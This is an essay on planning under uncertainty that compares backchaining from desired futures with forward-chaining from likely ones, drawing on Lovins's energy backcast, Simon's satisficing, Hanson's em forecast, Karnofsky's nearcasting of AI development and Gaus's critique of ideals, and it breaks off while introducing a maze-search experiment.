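# Starting from the Future You Want or from the Futures That Are Likely: Backchaining, Forward-Chaining and Privileging the Hypothesis

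## The two starting points and why the order matters

Backchaining and forward-chaining are two ways of planning for an uncertain future. A person who backchains picks a desirable outcome, the target future, then asks how probable it is and what would have to happen first, working back step by step to the present. A person who forward-chains starts from the present and the futures it most probably leads to, then asks how good each one is and what could improve it. The names come from automated reasoning, though planners use them more loosely. In automated reasoning, a forward-chaining program applies rules to known facts until it reaches a conclusion, while a backward-chaining program starts with a possible conclusion and looks for rules and facts that would support it.

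Suppose a thirty-year-old schoolteacher wonders what she will be doing at forty. If she backchains, she might start with the goal of owning a bakery. She asks what her chances are, then works backward through the steps it would take: a lease, some savings, a year or two of early mornings in someone else's kitchen, and an evening course this autumn. If she forward-chains, she starts with the job she has. Most likely she will still be teaching, perhaps as head of department or at another school. She asks how much she would like each of those lives and what would make them better, such as a shorter commute or a four-day week, and she may never consider owning a bakery.

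### What the two words run together

Advice to "start from the future you want" can mean several things, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

It can be advice about which future to consider first. Futures studies, the academic field concerned with this kind of long-range thinking, has for decades sorted futures into the possible, the probable and the preferable. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) describes probable futures as those we think likely, usually because of current trends. The central one is the "projected" future, in which business goes on as usual. Preferable futures depend on a value judgement, so they can range from the projected future to ones that most people would find preposterous. If the teacher most wants to go on teaching, both methods start from the same future, and they start from different ones only when the future someone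 wants is unlikely.

Direction of reasoning is a separate matter. The teacher could fix on the bakery and still plan forwards, from the evening course to the kitchen job to the lease. Kok, van Vliet and colleagues (2011), in *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development*, a report on scenario workshops about Europe's fresh water, keep the two properties apart: they classify scenarios by vantage point and, separately, by whether they include norms. (Backcasting, the field's own name for planning backward from a desirable future, is in their account a matter of how to attain such a future, whatever its likelihood. Backchaining as defined here adds the question of how probable it is.)

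Whether it is easier to reason forward or backward depends on the shape of the problem. In a paper maze with many dead ends and one route to the exit, starting at the exit avoids most of the dead ends. *Why people predict backward or forward* describes six studies built on this idea. Participants learned which emojis tended to lead to which others, then chose actions to reach the emojis that carried large rewards. People tended to reason backward from the reward when later states outnumbered earlier ones, and switched to reasoning forward when the reverse was true. Each choice saved effort, but the backward method was flawed because it is sensitive to how often a starting point occurs, as well as to how reliably it leads to the goal. For example, nearly everyone who owns a bakery once went to school, but going to school is not a good route to owning a bakery.

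The direction of planning may also affect how confident people feel. *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* compared people who planned the steps to a goal in chronological order with people who planned them in reverse. The backward planners were more motivated and had higher expectations of reaching the goal. They also performed better, so it is hard to say how much of their extra confidence was unwarranted.

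Finally, the probability of a future can depend on whether the person estimating it counts their own effort. The teacher's chance of owning a bakery at forty might be one in a thousand if she does nothing about it and one in ten if she takes the course and saves. Voros (2001), in *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*, uses the Moon landing as an example. In 1961 it was President Kennedy's preferred future but merely possible, because nobody yet knew how to do it. Work during the 1960s made it plausible and then probable. Anyone estimating its probability in 1961 had to decide whether to assume a lavishly funded programme or none, and two forecasters who agreed about everything else could have differed on that. A forecast of what will "probably happen" may also already include the effort the forecaster expects people to make, in which case a planner who adds her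 own effort on top counts it twice.

### Backward induction

Backward induction, a method from game theory, sounds like backchaining but works differently. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines it as a procedure that starts with the last moves in a game and finds the best choice for the player at each one. It then takes those choices as given, finds the best choices at the moves before them, and continues back to the start of the game.

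Suppose you can go left or right. If you go left, you then choose between a prize of 3 and a prize of 7. If you go right, a rival who does best when you do badly chooses whether you get 9 or 2. To decide, you work back from the last moves. You would choose the 7 on the left, and the rival would give you the 2 on the right, so you go left. A backchainer who starts from the 9 sees that she can only reach it by going right. When she then asks how likely the rival is to give her the 9, she should abandon that target. But she still won't know that she could get 7 by going left.

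Backward induction is safer than backchaining where a person can carry it out, because it works back from every possible ending rather than from one that somebody has picked. It is mostly practical in games with known rules, known payoffs and not too many branches, and a career has none of these.

### Why a perfect reasoner would not care

The standard way to compare actions under uncertainty is by expected value. For each future that might follow from an action, multiply its probability given that action by its value, then add up the results:

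EV(action) = Σ P(future given action) × value(future)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it keeps her dry but is a nuisance, and has a value (or "utility") of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and she should take the umbrella. If the values 5, 0 and 10 are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it at home. To choose between actions, one therefore needs some idea of how much better the best future is than the others, as well as which one it is.

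The words "given that action" also need care, because philosophers disagree about how to read them. Some read them as an ordinary conditional probability, others in terms of what the action would bring about. The two readings give different answers in certain puzzle cases but the same answer about umbrellas. For planning, it matters more that an umbrella has no effect on the rain, while the purpose of the teacher's evening course is to change the probability of the bakery. The formula should therefore use the probability that takes the action into account.

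The order matters because nobody can list every future and give each a probability and a value for every available action. Someone who could would reach the same decision whether she began with the most likely futures or the most desirable ones, because she would add up the same values, weighted by the same probabilities, in a different order.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations, or could, in choices of any complexity. His example was chess, where sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon proposed a rule much like backchaining, in which the chooser first searches for satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible outcomes all fall among them. He applied roughly this procedure to two middle-game positions, taking clearly won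 positions as the satisfactory outcomes, and needed to check fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

That is a very large saving, but it depends on the game being one where a player can recognise enough of the winning positions. The rule is also stricter than most planners are, since it accepts only an action that makes a satisfactory outcome certain. Nothing the teacher can do this autumn guarantees her a bakery, so Simon's rule would leave her with no plan. If she accepts an action that only might work, she needs the probabilities again.

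Experimental evidence suggests that people examine only some of their options and that the order affects what they choose. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin paid students to pick the largest of 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. With no time limit, the students still missed the best option almost 38% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the list was longest and the arithmetic hardest. In a version of the task that tracked how choices changed, most went through the options one by one and stopped at an amount that was good enough, which Simon had named satisficing. Some worked from the top of the screen to the bottom and did poorly when the good options were at the bottom. *A Satisficing Choice Model*, on consumer choice, also treats dependence on the order of evaluation as what separates satisficing from earlier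 models.

These students could see every option, and each option had one correct value. A person thinking about the next ten years also has to come up with the options, so she probably examines a smaller share of them, and her starting point probably matters more. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't test how people plan their lives.

### Four futures

For example, suppose exactly one of four futures will happen, and each has the probability it would have if everyone kept to their present plans.

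| Future | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20 | 12.0 |
| B | 30% | 40 | 12.0 |
| C | 9% | 10 | 0.9 |
| D | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 25.9 |

The expected value of carrying on is 25.9 points. A forward-chainer considers the futures in order of probability. After A and B, she has covered 90% of the probability and 24 of the 25.9 points, so she can sensibly stop there if time is short. She may never reach D, but her estimate of how things stand is hardly worse without it.

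A backchainer begins with D because it is by far the best, though it supplies only about 4% of the total. If she stops there, she knows a lot about a future that has a 1% chance of happening and nothing about B, which is less than half as good but thirty times as likely. If she continues in order of value, she comes to B next, and the two together still cover only 31% of the probability.

Both did the arithmetic correctly, but each left something out. The forward-chainer has not asked whether anyone could raise D's probability above 1%. The backchainer has asked that, but she doesn't know what the same effort might achieve on B. To settle the matter, they would have to compare actions, each with its own column of probabilities, and the table has only one column.

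### Some terms for probability

D's 1% is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Her prior is her credence before she considers a particular piece of evidence. Odds are often easier to work with than probabilities. They are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. Evidence that doubles the odds amounts to one bit.

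A claim that starts out very improbable can remain improbable even after strong evidence for it. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, give the example of Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue that affects about 1 person in 15,000. In their rough teaching figures, 70% of people with the syndrome have at least one of certain eye problems, compared with 7% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, or a little over three bits of evidence, but a patient with such an eye problem still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the disease. A second sign, a wrist so slender that the thumb and little finger overlap around it, has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the two signs are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it, the ratios multiply, and a patient with both signs has about a 0.6% chance of having the disease. Orloff and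 Bloom say that further testing might then be worthwhile because the disease can be so dangerous.

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about where to start. Critics of backchaining say that examining D first, when only its appeal sets it apart from countless other unlikely futures, is an error known as privileging the hypothesis. Its defenders answer that people can explore a future without believing in it. Whether they can is partly a question for psychology, since picturing D, or just wanting it, might raise a person's estimate above 1%. People also disagree about how far the estimate should move as a plan takes shape and news comes in. Two people who agree on the estimate may still disagree about whether D is worth ten years of anyone's work.

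## The case for starting from the future you want

The modern case for backchaining grew out of an argument about American energy. In the mid-1970s the United States used about 75 quads of energy a year (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units), and most official projections for 2000 were between 130 and 170. Officials and utilities were planning the mines, reactors and power stations that such growth would need. In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976) called this the hard path and described an alternative.

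Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, began with what people wanted energy for, such as warm rooms, light and transport. He estimated that 58% of the energy Americans used went on heat and 38% on motion. Only about 8% had to be electricity, yet electricity supplied 13%, and generating it took 29% of the country's fossil fuel. Starting from these uses let Lovins ask which of them needed a power station, rather than how many more power stations the country needed. He proposed a "soft path" that combined much more efficient energy use with small-scale renewable sources, burning coal for a few decades during the transition. On this path, energy use would be about 95 quads in 2000 and then decline, and renewable sources would meet virtually all of it by 2025.

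Lovins accused official planners of "extrapolating trend into destiny by self-fulfilling prophecy". He thought that anyone who worked forward from the present one power station at a time would not see the soft path.

### How backcasting works

Lovins called his method "backwards-looking analysis", according to *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007), a doctoral thesis that traces the method's history. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named it "backcasting" in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which describes it as setting policy goals and then working out how to meet them. His *Futures under glass* (1990) extended it to environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead.

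Quist summarises Robinson's method in six steps. Suppose a country wants to heat its homes without fossil fuels in forty years' time.

1. Determine the objectives. The planners decide what the study is for and what kind of future it should describe.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. "Without fossil fuels" becomes a number and a date, and the planners add limits, such as no colder homes.
3. Describe the present system. They record what heats homes now, how much fuel goes in and how much heat leaks out.
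4. Specify the exogenous variables, which are the things the planners take as given, such as population and winter temperatures.
5. Construct the scenario. This was the central step in the 1982 version, where the analyst modelled the economy of the final year and then derived the energy it would need. For heating, that means the number of homes, their insulation and the heaters in them.
6. Analyse the impacts. The planners work out what the scenario would do to the economy, society and the environment. If the new heaters need more electricity than the country could generate, they go back and change the scenario.

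These steps test whether a future is physically possible and identify what it would take to get there. Unlike backchaining, they don't assess how probable it is. Robinson wanted to compare several futures for feasibility and side effects, not to produce a blueprint, and he allowed that planners could also work back from a future they hoped to avoid.

Backcasters recommend the method only for certain kinds of problems. According to Quist, the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued in 1996 that it suits complex, persistent problems that need major change, especially where present trends are part of the problem and markets won't solve it. There also has to be enough time for a radical alternative to develop. A national energy system meets these conditions, unlike next year's school timetable. Planners have since applied the method to Dutch farming, to companies such as Ikea, to climate pathways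 and, in *AI 2040: Plan A*, to artificial intelligence.

### What forecasts leave out

Backcasters' main complaint about forecasts is that they carry present trends and institutions forward. American energy forecasters had some reason to do this, because energy use had risen in step with national income for decades. The 1973 oil embargo broke that link by drawing attention to efficiency, according to *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-range American energy forecasts. Lovins noted that official forecasts as late as 1972 had ignored both conservation and the effect of prices on demand. Dreborg worried more broadly that people get their sense of what is reasonable from present trends, and so may never consider an option that breaks with them.

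A forecast can also change what happens. If utilities expect demand to double, they order power stations, and that money can't go on insulation. Lovins estimated that new plants under President Ford's energy programme for 1976–85 would take about three-quarters of the country's net private domestic investment, when the energy sector had recently needed a quarter. Each new plant would make the soft path harder to achieve. The same effect can also favour a desirable future. The Blog of the APA's *Backcasting* (2026) points out that a scenario becomes more likely if enough people work towards it.

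But forecasts can also defeat themselves. Lovins gave the example of utilities that built for high demand, ran short of cash and raised their prices, which slowed the growth they had built for. Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 forecast of electricity demand that the US Atomic Energy Commission designed to sell nuclear plants. Its optimism helped bring in early orders, but costs didn't fall as predicted, growth in demand slowed after 1973, and new orders had vanished by the 1980s. Planning around a future seems to make the parts that planners control, such as reactor orders, more likely, without necessarily bringing about the rest.

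Backcasters also object to treating the future only as something to predict. In *Walking together by asking questions*, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) write that futures are "not only a matter of likelihood but also a matter of choice". They argue that planners usually put feasibility ahead of desirability, and should instead start by asking what they would like to happen, even if it looks unlikely now. This argument is strongest where the planner controls most of the outcome, as when the schoolteacher decides whether to take an evening course. It is weaker for a country's energy use, which depends on the choices of millions of people, each of whom has to forecast what the others will do.

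### Conditions that show up from the other end

Working backward can also reveal necessary conditions that someone choosing from familiar actions would miss. Lovins asked why Americans weren't already using the cheap efficiency measures that his path depended on. He found obstacles that had little to do with energy supply, such as more than 3,000 conflicting and often obsolete building codes. Engineers also had no reason to install less heating equipment, because their fee was a fixed percentage of the price of what they installed.

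He also thought a district heating scheme, which pipes hot water to a whole neighbourhood, could start out burning coal and use solar collectors later, if its hot-water tanks were the right size for the neighbourhood. Someone comparing boilers on this year's costs would have no reason to consider whether the tanks would suit solar heating later.

The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz made the same point with the American defence budget. He observed that people who want a smaller budget tend to do what they already know how to do, so a blogger writes a post, a professional writer writes a book and an academic publishes papers. Swartz called this a theory of action. A theory of change starts from the goal, and the planner builds it by asking how, concretely, to achieve each step.

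The budget shrinks if Congress passes a smaller one, which takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature. So the campaigner has to ask what moves politicians to support something, and how to convince a politician with a given set of beliefs that a smaller defence budget would advance them. Politicians listen to people they trust, so she needs to find out who those people are, and then who could persuade them. It may take many more steps to reach something she could do right away. That action might still be writing an article, but she would know which few people had to read it.

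Only some steps in this chain are necessary. Congress has to pass the budget, but winning over politicians' confidants is only one way to bring that about. A recession or a peace treaty might lead Congress to pass it without any campaign. Someone who works backward can easily lose track of which steps the goal requires and which belong only to the route she happened to think of.

### An unreasonably specific story

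*Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a 2026 post on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, similarly argues that people who work on AI safety should be able to give at least one concrete account of how their work leads to the outcome they want. The author wants to lower the chance that humanity wipes itself out with superintelligent AI, but a day spent filling in forms and reviewing submissions is only distantly connected to that goal.

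One example in the post is research into cheaper ways to monitor AI systems. Monitoring doesn't make a system safer in itself, but it might let people get useful work out of more capable systems before they become dangerous. For the research to matter, the leading AI companies have to adopt it, which they are more likely to do if the monitoring is cheap. The researcher therefore needs to work at one of those companies or publicise the research well enough for them to notice. Once this reasoning is written down, other people can challenge each step, for example by asking whether the companies pay any attention to outside research.

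The author accepts that being this specific makes for a worse forecast, since every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. If a story has six steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 26% chance. With only three such steps, it would have a 51% chance. The author's answer is that the story is there to test a plan rather than to predict anything. If nobody can think of even one way for a plan to work, that is a very bad sign. (Whether people can work on a detailed story without coming to believe it is a separate question.)

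I think this is a good reason to write the story, but the test is easy to pass. In another of the post's examples, someone talks to friends and family about extinction risk. Friends are members of the public, politicians listen to the public, and international agreements need politicians. The author calls this chain entirely sound but concedes that it shows only that the action would help, not that it would help more than something else.

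### How Lovins's numbers turned out

Lovins's article is one of the few backcasts old and precise enough to check. The table compares his figure for 2000 with others from the time, in exajoules (a quad is about 1.055 exajoules).

| Projection of US energy use in 2000 | Exajoules | Compared with actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Last official forecast before the 1973 embargo | 201 | 95% too high |
| Official forecast, as revised by 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
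| Hudson and Jorgenson (economists), 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |
| Institute for Energy Analysis, Oak Ridge, 1976 | 107 to 133 | 4% to 29% too high |
| Lovins, 1976 | 100 | 3% too low |
| Actual use | 103 | |

The Oak Ridge range comes from Lovins's article and the other forecasts from Craig and colleagues, who found that actual use was lower than almost every forecaster of the 1970s had thought plausible. Hudson and Jorgenson got the prices of oil and electricity about right, but their forecast was still off by more than 60%. Lovins had argued that Americans could roughly double what they got from each unit of energy by shortly after 2000. By 2012, according to RMI, the energy institute he co-founded, the country was using half the energy it would have used at its 1975 level of energy productivity.

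Many experts had dismissed Lovins. *Soft vs hard energy paths* collects ten critical essays on the article, including "The Road Not Taken--and Wisely So". Craig and colleagues also report a survey in which close to 200 energy experts graded the major studies of the period from A to E. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins an E for analytical quality, and those who favoured conservation gave him an A minus. Both groups rated his influence at A or A minus, so the article may have helped bring about the figure it gave. Nobody can say how much, because high oil prices also pushed in that direction.

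He was much less accurate about how the country would get there. Craig and colleagues point out that his curve shows energy use decreasing, when it rose by 1.7% a year during the 1990s. He had renewables supplying 26% of energy in 2000, but they supplied 7%. (The review's percentages for the full mix don't add up to 100, so these are approximate, but the gap is large.) He also had renewables meeting virtually all needs by 2025, and RMI concedes in the title of its 2026 fifty-year retrospective, *The Road Not Yet Taken*, that this didn't happen. According to the retrospective, the cost of solar panels has fallen by 99.9% since 1976. That year Lovins had listed cheap solar electricity among the technologies that would be convenient but in no way essential, so working back from a solar economy had not led him to predict which solar technology would become cheap.

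The method may not deserve much credit for getting the total right, because a forecast's errors can cancel out. Craig and colleagues describe a 1963 study that was about right for 1980 because energy use grew faster than expected before the embargo and slower afterwards. Its middle projection for 2000 was 37% too high. Lovins's figure of 95 quads also depended on the country taking the soft path. The country took perhaps half of it and still used almost the amount of energy he had projected.

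Working backward may not be why Lovins's figure was accurate, either. The Oak Ridge institute worked forward from demographic and economic trends and assumed a more modest conservation programme. It thought the lower end of its range more probable, and that end was about as accurate as Lovins's figure. In the late 1970s the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and correctly concluded that growth in electricity use was likely to slow. Looking closely at what people used energy for seems to have helped whether forecasters worked backward or forward.

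Lovins is only one case, and people remember it partly because he was right. In 1973 President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to cut American oil imports to zero by 1980. According to Craig and colleagues, it came with a graph that had little or no analysis behind it, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. A fair count of how often desired futures come about would have to include Project Independence, even though it was hardly careful backcasting. No such count existed when Quist reviewed the field, and none of the earlier evaluations of backcasting projects had set out to measure the projects' effects five or more years later.

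### Committing to the wrong end

A common objection to backchaining is that the planner may pick the wrong target and then build everything around it. Before the Second World War, the Japanese navy expected a war with the United States to be decided by one battle between the fleets, like its victory over Russia at Tsushima in 1905. Its planners worked back from that battle to the ships and tactics they would need. They intended submarines mainly to wear down enemy warships beforehand, so the navy made little effort to attack American supply ships and neglected to protect its own. The war was long, and losing merchant ships did Japan enormous damage.

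Swartz's campaigner runs the same risk on a smaller scale. She probably wants a smaller defence budget for the sake of something else, such as fewer wars. If she spends five years building an organisation to cut the budget, she may be slow to notice a better way to prevent wars, and her staff and donors may not want to hear about it.

One reply, from Robinson's later work, is to let the target change. In what he called second-generation backcasting, as Quist describes it, residents of the Georgia basin in western Canada used a computer model to build futures for their region. They judged how desirable the consequences were and adjusted their choices until the result matched their preferences better. Finding out what they wanted was part of the exercise. This should catch a target that people stop liking once they see it in detail, but it helps less when everyone involved shares the same mistake,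 as Japan's naval planners largely did.

The philosopher William MacAskill replies differently, suggesting that we aim for what he calls viatopia, an intermediate state from which society would be well placed to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He has the arrival of superintelligent AI in mind, but the idea also works for smaller plans. The schoolteacher could aim to have some savings and a free day each week by thirty-five, which would help her start a bakery or do any of several other things she might prefer by then.

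A looser target, however, gives the planner less to work back from. One person might think that competitive markets with heavy redistribution would put society in this promising position, while another might want new global institutions. Both could accept viatopia as the goal and then work back to quite different laws. The LessWrong post calls for a story specific enough to criticise, which is hard to write when nobody has described the destination.

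A planner can sometimes choose something definite to build and still keep options open. Lovins pointed out that solar collectors, wind-driven heat pumps, a nearby factory or a geothermal well could all heat the hot-water tanks later, so he didn't have to predict correctly which one would.

### Choosing the action first

The other worry is that people will say they have worked backward when they haven't, which some critics call fake backchaining. Suppose the schoolteacher wants to take the evening course because a friend is taking it. She can easily explain that the course leads to a kitchen job, the job to a lease and the lease to a bakery. Her explanation looks like a plan that started from the bakery, and it wrongly suggests that she has compared the course with other ways of opening one.

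In a subtler version, she does start from the bakery but overlooks a step she would rather not examine, such as the savings she doesn't have. Groups do this too. A facilitator writing for the Association of Professional Futurists lists skipping one or more steps among the usual failures of backcasting sessions, and gives the example of a group that is conspiring in a beer hall one year and seizing power the next.

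It would be more honest for the teacher to say that she likes the sound of the course and has thought only one step ahead, and it might also be better for her. If she is just curious, she will probably keep picking up information that could later turn into a plan, whereas an invented plan gives her a reason to ignore whatever doesn't fit. If so, urging everyone to backchain could do harm, because some people without a plan will make one up. This is a judgement from experience, and I don't know of any study that has tested it.

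One rough check is to point out a flaw and watch what happens. If a friend tells the teacher that she could sell bread from a market stall and skip the lease, and she wants the bakery, she should be pleased to hear of an easier way to start. If she gets annoyed, or agrees and changes nothing, the course was probably the point all along. (Or the friend's advice was bad.)

*Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* acknowledges the problem, saying that a person who asks how her work leads to a good future should sometimes conclude that it doesn't, and consider changing direction. Yet the post's example about monitoring begins with research that someone already wants to do, then looks for a chain connecting it to the goal. It would be safer to start from the goal, write down several chains, and only then check whether any of them includes one's current job.

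## The case for starting from the futures that are likely

People who prefer to start from likely futures often give chess as their example. Good players spend most of the game building general advantages, such as extra pieces, a safer king and more room to move, because these help in almost any ending. They plan for a particular checkmate only when it is a few moves away. They don't choose one at the start, such as trapping the enemy king on the left-hand edge with a king and a rook, and work backwards from it.

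Planning back from a checkmate is difficult because of the backward branching factor, the number of states that could have come immediately before a given one. Suppose a game ends with only a white king on c4, a white rook on a1 and a black king checkmated on a4. The rook must have moved last. It could have come from any of seven squares, and it could have captured a queen, a rook, a bishop, a knight or nothing on a1. That makes 35 possible positions one move earlier, each with predecessors of its own, and there are a vast number of other checkmates.

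Chess also branches quickly going forward (Simon's figure was 10²⁴ variations). But a player looking forward can stop after a few moves and judge the position by rough signs, such as who has more pieces. She has no similar way to tell whether a position is forty moves from a particular checkmate.

Outside chess, the backward branching factor is often small. A manager who wants a project approved has to give a presentation, which requires slides, which require last quarter's figures, so she starts by getting the figures. Advocates of general advantage accept this kind of backchaining, but object to backchaining from distant targets that people could reach in many ways. They would tell the schoolteacher to learn to manage people, whether or not she ever opened a bakery.

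Even in chess, though, it helps to know something about endings. A player who knows that a king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king will avoid trading down to that position. By 2018, programmers had solved the positions with up to seven pieces by working back from every possible checkmate, but a game starts with 32.

The signs of general advantage can also mislead, especially in fields where people have little experience. The Tet Offensive of 1968 helped turn American opinion against the Vietnam War, even though it was a military defeat for the North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong. Anyone counting soldiers and territory would have called the offensive a mistake. An American planner who had started from the ways the United States could lose might have been better prepared for the shift in opinion.

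### The decisive battle

The usual historical example is the Japanese navy, which planned backward from one great fleet battle and neglected its merchant ships. The historians David Evans and Mark Peattie support this part of the story in *Kaigun* (1997), a history of the navy up to 1941, concluding that it had prepared for a battle and not for a war. The navy didn't put convoy protection under a single command until November 1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) attributed about 55% of Japan's merchant shipping losses to submarines.

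The American half of the story is less accurate. Critics of backchaining say that the Americans also believed in a decisive battle until they lost their battleships at Pearl Harbor, and then switched to advancing from island to island, gaining a little advantage each time. Edward Miller's *War Plan Orange* (1991) shows that American planners had been working for decades on an advance across the Pacific that would end with a blockade of Japan. They expected a big fleet battle on the way, but they didn't expect it to finish the war. So both navies were planning towards a particular ending, and the Americans had chosen a better one, since Japan depended on imports.

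Defenders of backchaining reply instead that the Japanese planners considered too few scenarios. If their goal was to stop Western powers breaking up the empire, they could have listed the main ways to do that: diplomacy, deterrence, defence on land and control of the sea. That list is short enough to examine one item at a time. They could also have listed the ways Japan might lose, and because Japan imported most of its oil, they would probably have thought of losing its tankers.

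Forward-chaining doesn't prevent this mistake. A planner who starts from the present can also spend all her time on aircraft and never think about ships. The Japanese case is good evidence against planning backward from a single ending, but it is little evidence about whether to plan backward or forward.

### Predicting before judging

Another reason to start from likely futures is that people may forecast badly when they already know which answer they want. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) tries to avoid this by predicting first and judging afterwards. He assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a cheap working copy of it, an "em", on a computer. He then applies standard results from economics and other sciences, one topic at a time, to work out what would follow. Where he needs a further assumption, he chooses the most likely one or one simple enough to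 analyse.

For example, an employer who needs more workers can copy an em that already does the job well. With so many workers available, wages fall to near the cost of running the hardware, and most ems work for half or more of their waking hours. Ordinary humans can no longer earn wages, though those with investments grow rich quickly.

Hanson leaves the evaluation until near the end, after chapters on cooling pipes, law and love. He concludes that the em world does well on the utilitarian test of how many creatures find their lives worth living. A reader who had judged this future before studying it might have considered only its low wages. Hanson also gives advice that depends on the forecast, such as to own assets rather than rely on wages.

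Hanson told Andy Fitch, in the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he was trying to be "positive and not normative", meaning that he wanted to describe this world without recommending it. He thought many people use the future as an excuse to reaffirm their values and don't much care what will actually happen. He also cited construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. On his reading, people tend to think about the future abstractly, which makes them more gullible and prone to wishful thinking. They are more careful about what is true when they think about concrete things.

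Predicting first can still help people who want to change the future. The Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) quotes Hanson calling his forecast a "no-action baseline", a picture of what is likely if we do nothing, which can help us work out what to change. A doctor does something similar when she tells a patient how an illness usually develops without treatment. In his research proposal *AI as Software Broad Analysis*, Hanson (2015) applied the idea to AI safety. He argued that solutions that work in every context can be expensive, so people who want to reduce the risks should find out how AI will develop and aim their solutions at that.

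Leaving values out of a forecast is harder than this suggests, because the forecaster has to choose what to describe. The economist Bryan Caplan complains in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that a neutral author would have given about half the book to biological humans, who by his estimate get about 2% of it. Hanson also chose the starting point. He thinks brain emulation is the likely route to the next era, but nearly everything in the book depends on that assumption. He told Fitch that making simplifying assumptions, as theorists usually do, is like looking for the keys under the lamppost. The book is therefore mainly a forecast of what would happen if ems came first, and readers still have to judge how likely that is.

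### Planning for a world like today's

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund work that would make advanced AI go well, but many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. In 2022 he proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen in a world otherwise much like today's. He took the name from nowcasting, such as estimating who would win an election held today.

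Karnofsky's example is an imaginary company called Magma, which has good reason to think it could build AI capable of automating scientific research within about a year. It trains its systems by having people approve or disapprove of what they do. It could delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful competitor getting there first. Apart from this, the world has changed fairly little. A planner can ask what Magma should do with those months and what kinds of research today would help it most. She can then ask how the real future is likely to differ and whether that would change her answers.

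Karnofsky gave several reasons for starting from this scenario. It is easy to picture in detail. If such AI does arrive soon, people will have little time to think then, so thinking in advance will be worth more. Planners could also repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their conclusions changed, though he wouldn't even call this a "good" way to get feedback.

These reasons don't include the scenario being the most likely one, and Karnofsky expected reality to differ from it. The scenario assumes the world has barely changed a year before AI can automate science, which would require a very sudden transition, and he thought the transition would probably be more gradual. Nearcasting begins from the present, as forward-chaining does, but it doesn't rank futures by probability. One critic objected to the name because nowcasters have a track record and find out fairly soon whether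 they were right. A nearcaster may wait years, and the event may never happen in the form she assumed.

### Social worlds unlike ours

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus gave a more general reason for staying close to the present. *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) is about whether a picture of a perfectly just society should guide reformers. Gaus imagines many possible "social worlds", each with its own institutions and background facts, arranged by how similar they are to ours. He argues that we can judge nearby worlds fairly reliably because we have evidence from institutions like theirs. We know least about the worlds most unlike our own, and the ideal is probably one of those.

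A city that wants to know what would happen if it hired a hundred more police officers can look at its own records and at other cities. It can predict much less about a society with no police, because the courts, the schools and people's habits would presumably be different too, and each would affect the others.

These interactions matter to Gaus's argument because, if every improvement brought a society closer to the ideal, reformers could make one improvement after another without needing to know where they were going. The ideal is useful as a guide only if some improvements lead away from it, just as a walker who always goes uphill may end up on a small hill with the mountain still across the valley. But then reformers sometimes have to choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and an uncertain, much larger one in another direction, which Gaus calls "the Choice". Those who always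 choose the ideal ask people to give up real gains in justice for a society that nobody can describe reliably.

The strength of this argument depends on how quickly our knowledge declines as we consider worlds less like our own. Suppose a nearby reform is worth 10 points and has a 90% chance of working, while the ideal is worth 100 points and has a 5% chance of being as good as people think. If both are worth nothing when they fail, the reform has an expected value of 9 and the ideal 5. If the 5% rises to 10%, the ideal's expected value becomes 10, slightly more than the reform's. A reformer would find it hard to tell which percentage was right, because she would be estimating it for a world she knows little about.

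Gaus's argument is about how similar a future is to the present, not how probable it is. It supports starting from the likely futures when the near future will probably resemble the present, but if large changes are likely, it implies that the likely futures are hard to judge too. For example, Gaus would have had as much reason to distrust a description of Hanson's em cities as a description of utopia.

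### The robots in the maze

Computer search programs can also get stuck on a small hill. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested whether a program might do better if it stopped aiming at its goal. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicated the goal's direction. The program kept a population of 250 networks, scored each one, and bred new ones by making random changes to the high scorers. A run stopped when a robot finished close enough to the goal, or after 250,000 attempts.

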